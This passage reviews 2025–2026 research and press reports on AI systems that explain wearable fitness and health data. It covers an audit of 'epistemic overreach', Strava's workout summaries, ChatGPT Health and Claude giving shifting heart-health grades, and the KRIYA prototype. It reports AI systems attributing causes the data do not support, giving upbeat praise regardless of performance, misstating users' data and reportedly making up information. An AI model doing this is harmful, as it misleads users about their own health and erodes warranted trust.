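In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models go beyond the data in this way. An explanation shows what they call *epistemic overreach* when it implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if it happens to be true.

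The researchers used data from three earlier studies that tracked American college students. They picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below their recent average. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, then explained each day using three days of data.

Each model explained each unusual day six times, once for every combination of three amounts of data and two prompts. The data covered activity, sleep and mood alone; those plus signals such as phone use; or all of that plus context such as location or the academic calendar. One prompt only asked what might have caused the unusual day. The other told the model to keep to the evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty.

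Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it named an unsupported cause. The table shows the average number of "yes" answers, calculated from the published scores. The ranges cover the three groups of students.

| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt to keep to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 3.2–3.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.2–2.7 | 2.0–2.4 |
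| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9–1.9 | 0.7–1.1 |

These numbers look small partly because four of the 16 questions are about the timing of events, which the models almost never got wrong. Unsupported causes were the most common fault. The models often described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. With the simple prompt, Claude answered "yes" to 30–39% of the questions about causes, 23–26% of those about overconfidence and 17–22% of those about diagnosing a condition or state of mind.

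More data reduced overreach in two of the groups but not in the third, whose records included students' own classes and deadlines. A deadline the next morning doesn't show that a student lay awake worrying, even if it is a convincing explanation for a bad night.

The stricter prompt reduced overreach by about 60% for GPT-5-nano but by only 6–18% for Qwen. It also made the explanations more cautious in tone, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out that even "could reflect fatigue" goes too far if nothing in the data suggests fatigue. Hedged medical answers, which other researchers have tested, pose a different problem because a user could look up the truth.

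The audit has several weaknesses. Two of the researchers checked 100 explanations and agreed with each other 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach, but they don't report how often they agreed with Claude's grades. They also told Claude to ignore outside knowledge, so it might mark down an explanation that any runner would accept, such as one that attributes a slow pace to a steep hill. Companies have much stronger models than the three in the audit, and those may overreach less. A model could also get a perfect score by repeating the step count, which would be accurate but useless.

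### Strava's workout summaries

Some athletes have complained about summaries of that kind. In October 2024 the fitness app Strava launched Athlete Intelligence, which automatically added a short AI-written summary to paying subscribers' workouts. *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?* (Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 297 Reddit threads about the feature, with 5,692 comments, from its first six months.

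Many users said the summaries repeated what they could already see in the charts. One compared this to someone pointing at the screen and saying "this line is high". Others got comparisons that ignored the circumstances. One runner was told that their pace was down on an uphill run, although Strava records elevation. The comparison was true, but it made a sensible pace look like poor performance.

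The summaries also treated each workout in isolation, apart from a comparison with the past 30 days. Athletes plan over longer periods, and an easy run may be easy on purpose. The tone was always upbeat, so a user recovering from shoulder surgery received praise for "crushing" a slow pace. Another user enjoyed the encouragement at first but found it meaningless after realising that it came regardless of performance.

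Beginners and people with few friends on Strava were sometimes grateful for the same praise. One user with little social network said it "actually really works for me". Another liked the four-week evaluation because it showed them things they would have missed.

Shalawadi and colleagues suggest that AI should look for patterns across many workouts, such as a sudden rise in training load, and leave individual workouts to the athlete. This division is sensible because an athlete knows about a headwind but may not notice a gradual change over six weeks. Reddit attracts complaints, so the comments can't show what most subscribers thought. They also end in March 2025, so they can't show how well newer versions work.

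### Health grades that keep changing

Other assistants go further and assess the user's health. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) describes a columnist's test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had just released to people on a waiting list. He gave it data on 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. It gave him an F, but his doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test.

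When he questioned the grade, the chatbot called it a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". That warning would have been more useful if it had appeared with the F. After he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. He then repeated the question several times and got grades from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave grades from C to B− for the same query.

Both assistants relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that these estimates are an average of 13% too low, so a true value of 40 would appear as about 35. The columnist's resting heart rate also shifted whenever he bought a new watch. ChatGPT treated these shifts as signs of his health, although the pattern suggests that some of them came from the change of sensor.

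OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wide swings and was working to make answers more stable, and Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary. This was one columnist's test of early products, and he had asked for a grade. But both assistants declined to estimate when he would die, so they could have declined to grade his heart too. A user who asks only once can't know that the next answer might be two grades higher. The columnist had better results with narrower requests, such as charting how his activity changed after he had children.

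An assistant can also misstate the user's data before interpreting them. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), physicians and medical students compared advice from GPT Health and two research models on 30 wearable records, without knowing which system had written it. The two physicians rated GPT Health 3.8 out of 5 on average for describing the data accurately, compared with 4.8 and 4.7 for the research models. The researchers were testing their own models, and those models may have suited the task better, but statements about dates and values are easy to check against the record.

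Google's AI Health Coach has had a mixed reception. It is a main feature of Google Health, which replaced the Fitbit app in 2026 (Bhatia, 2026, *I've used Google Health for 2 months*). In August, TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* reported that Fitbit users were furious about information the AI had made up. *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) reported that the coach was still unpopular in late November. But Evans (2026), in *I wanted to hate Google Health's new AI Coach chatbot*, ended up liking it. None of these reports can show how often the coach is wrong.

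### KRIYA, a companion that offers guesses

Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Designing KRIYA*, tried a different approach. They designed a companion that explores data with its user and does not judge whether she has met a target. The prototype, KRIYA, had four parts:

- In a chat, the user could ask about her steps and sleep.
- A Morning Forecast used sleep, schedule and weather to predict the day, and invited her to choose a "Comfort Zone", a realistic range in place of a single goal.
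- An Evening Debrief compared the day with that range. It gave a "Surprise Score" for how far the day had departed from expectations, and a "Detective Mode" suggested possible reasons.
- What-If Planning showed the chance of staying within the next day's Comfort Zone and how a small change, such as a walk after class, might alter it.

The user chooses a Comfort Zone to suit her day, so it is not a prediction interval. She could raise her chance of success just by widening the zone.

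The researchers interviewed 18 college students by video for an hour each, between late November 2025 and early January 2026. The students' use of health apps ranged from never to several times a day. Each student chose the most familiar of four invented scenarios, such as a rainy day with a long meeting, and worked through it with made-up data and scripted replies.

Students liked seeing reasons as well as numbers. One said he was more interested in why a figure was low than in the figure itself. Several preferred a range to a pass-or-fail target, and one said KRIYA helped him see that missing a goal for a couple of days was all right.

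The students' trust depended on whether KRIYA showed its reasoning and the possibility that it was wrong. "It's fine if it's not right all the time," one said, provided it presented its explanation as a guess. They were less forgiving of errors in the data. Another student said that if KRIYA got his steps wrong, it would give "a whole wrong picture". Mistakes like those the physicians found in GPT Health's advice might therefore reduce trust more than a wrong guess about a bad night's sleep. A third student was uncomfortable with questions from KRIYA about things he hadn't told it.

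A plausible explanation can feel personal without being based on anything about the person. One student trusted an explanation because it "actually made sense" with her own day, which she had spent in meetings. The researchers had written it for an invented day that she had picked as most like her life, and it would probably have made sense to anyone with a lot of meetings.

### A quick answer or a conversation

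KRIYA took more effort to use than an ordinary dashboard, and some students found it too much. A figure of 30% confused one student, who asked where the percentages came from. Another wanted "a simple click one thing and I'm done". A third said they might use it in the morning, but not on a busy day. If the forecast and the debrief took two minutes each, daily use would take about 24 hours a year.

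Zhu, Yoo and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a quick check and a deeper conversation. Deciding what to include in the quick check is difficult. If it shows "stress probably reduced your steps" and the doubts appear only after another tap, many users will never see them, just as most of the women testing OvulaRing never opened the help page. A companion could display "You walked 2,500 fewer steps than usual, and your data don't show why". This takes no longer to read, and users who want to work out the reason can continue to the conversation.

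Zhu, Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that goals and performance feedback can help with training, rehabilitation and forming habits, and that people who thrive on them may find KRIYA too indirect. For example, someone building up her walking after an operation may need a distance target for the day more than a discussion of the previous day's activity.

### Interfaces that users designed themselves

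In the study *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (Bhat, Shah and colleagues, 2026), 14 people redesigned Apple's or Google's health app using Figma Make, an AI tool that turns descriptions into working screens. The study ran between June and August 2026. Before starting, participants rated nine possible qualities of a health app. They rated transparency about how the app calculates its figures highest, with an average of 4.64 out of 5, and putting numbers in context, as in "step count was low due to ...", lowest, with 3.21.

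Many of the participants' designs linked one measurement to another or to daily life. One participant planned an app that would detect unusual readings and ask whether the user was ill, travelling, resting or busy before giving advice. The user is the person most likely to know what caused such readings.

Another participant's design showed the user that she slept "18% longer on days with 7,000+ steps". Free time could produce this figure, but readers could easily conclude that walking improves sleep. Suppose that over 30 days a woman sleeps eight hours on 10 free days and six hours on 20 workdays, however much she walks. She reaches 7,000 steps on eight of the free days and four of the workdays. Her average sleep is then 7.3 hours on high-step days and 6.2 hours on the others, a difference of 18%, although walking has no effect.

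Bhat and colleagues therefore recommend that apps make uncertainty and missing context visible, and present correlations without claiming causation. The summaries of what participants asked the tool to build include forecasts, a health score and a competition with friends, but no ranges or margins of error. One participant considered showing the quality of the AI's output but asked only for a workout tracker. Each change took two to ten minutes to generate, so participants may have dropped ideas they cared about.

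Koustuv Saha co-authored this study, the KRIYA study and the audit, so their shared support for showing the limits of the data does not come from independent teams.

### From approval to daily use

The students gave KRIYA a median score of 76.25 out of 100 for ease of use, above the usual benchmark of about 68. They rated it fairly suitable for its purpose, with a median of 14 out of 20 on a four-question scale, or 3.5 out of 5 per question. Neither score measures how much they reflected. The students were interpreting an invented person's day, with a researcher present who had helped create KRIYA or worked with those who had.

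The ratings in the co-design study give reason to be cautious about such approval. Participants gave an average of 4.64 out of 5 to the statement that the tool had helped them understand what their data meant. The screens they designed did not use their own health data, so they may have been rating what the tool could eventually do for them. Complaints from a one-hour session are more informative than praise, because a volunteer might praise a tool to be polite but has little reason to pretend that a percentage is confusing.

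The students' tolerance of mistakes is also untested, because KRIYA never gave them a wrong explanation of a night that had really worried them. Patients may have different priorities. Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD*, asked eight people aged 64 to 82 with heart disease to keep a diary of their tracking for a week. These patients put their bodily sensations ahead of the data and were cautiously optimistic about AI.

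Wearables can help people reflect in daily life even without a written story. Weller, Cassin and Maury (2026), in *Somatic Intelligence*, interviewed a woman with long COVID who had learned to tell different kinds of exertion apart by comparing her device's readings with how she felt. Another woman's device indicated that she had been stressed on days she already knew were bad. The five wearable users in the study all practised techniques for noticing bodily sensations, so they were probably better at such comparisons than most people.

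Studies of AI coaches have rarely looked for this kind of learning. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), seven students talked to a coach about their own data over several days and rated each reply from one to five stars. The ratings measured how much students liked the replies, but not whether the replies changed their thinking.

In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), clinicians and lifestyle coaches rated the system's plans, but the study did not follow any users. The researchers intend to test next whether such plans change people's habits. The system sometimes advised people to walk even more when they were already very active but slept too little.

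To test how an AI companion affects reflection, researchers would need participants' own data, several weeks, and a record of what participants thought before seeing the AI's response. They could ask participants to note each morning how they had slept and why, then randomly show them either a suggested cause or an observation followed by a question. If a participant wrote that a crying baby had kept her awake, but a month later attributed that night to stress, as the companion had suggested, the suggestion would have replaced her own more accurate account.
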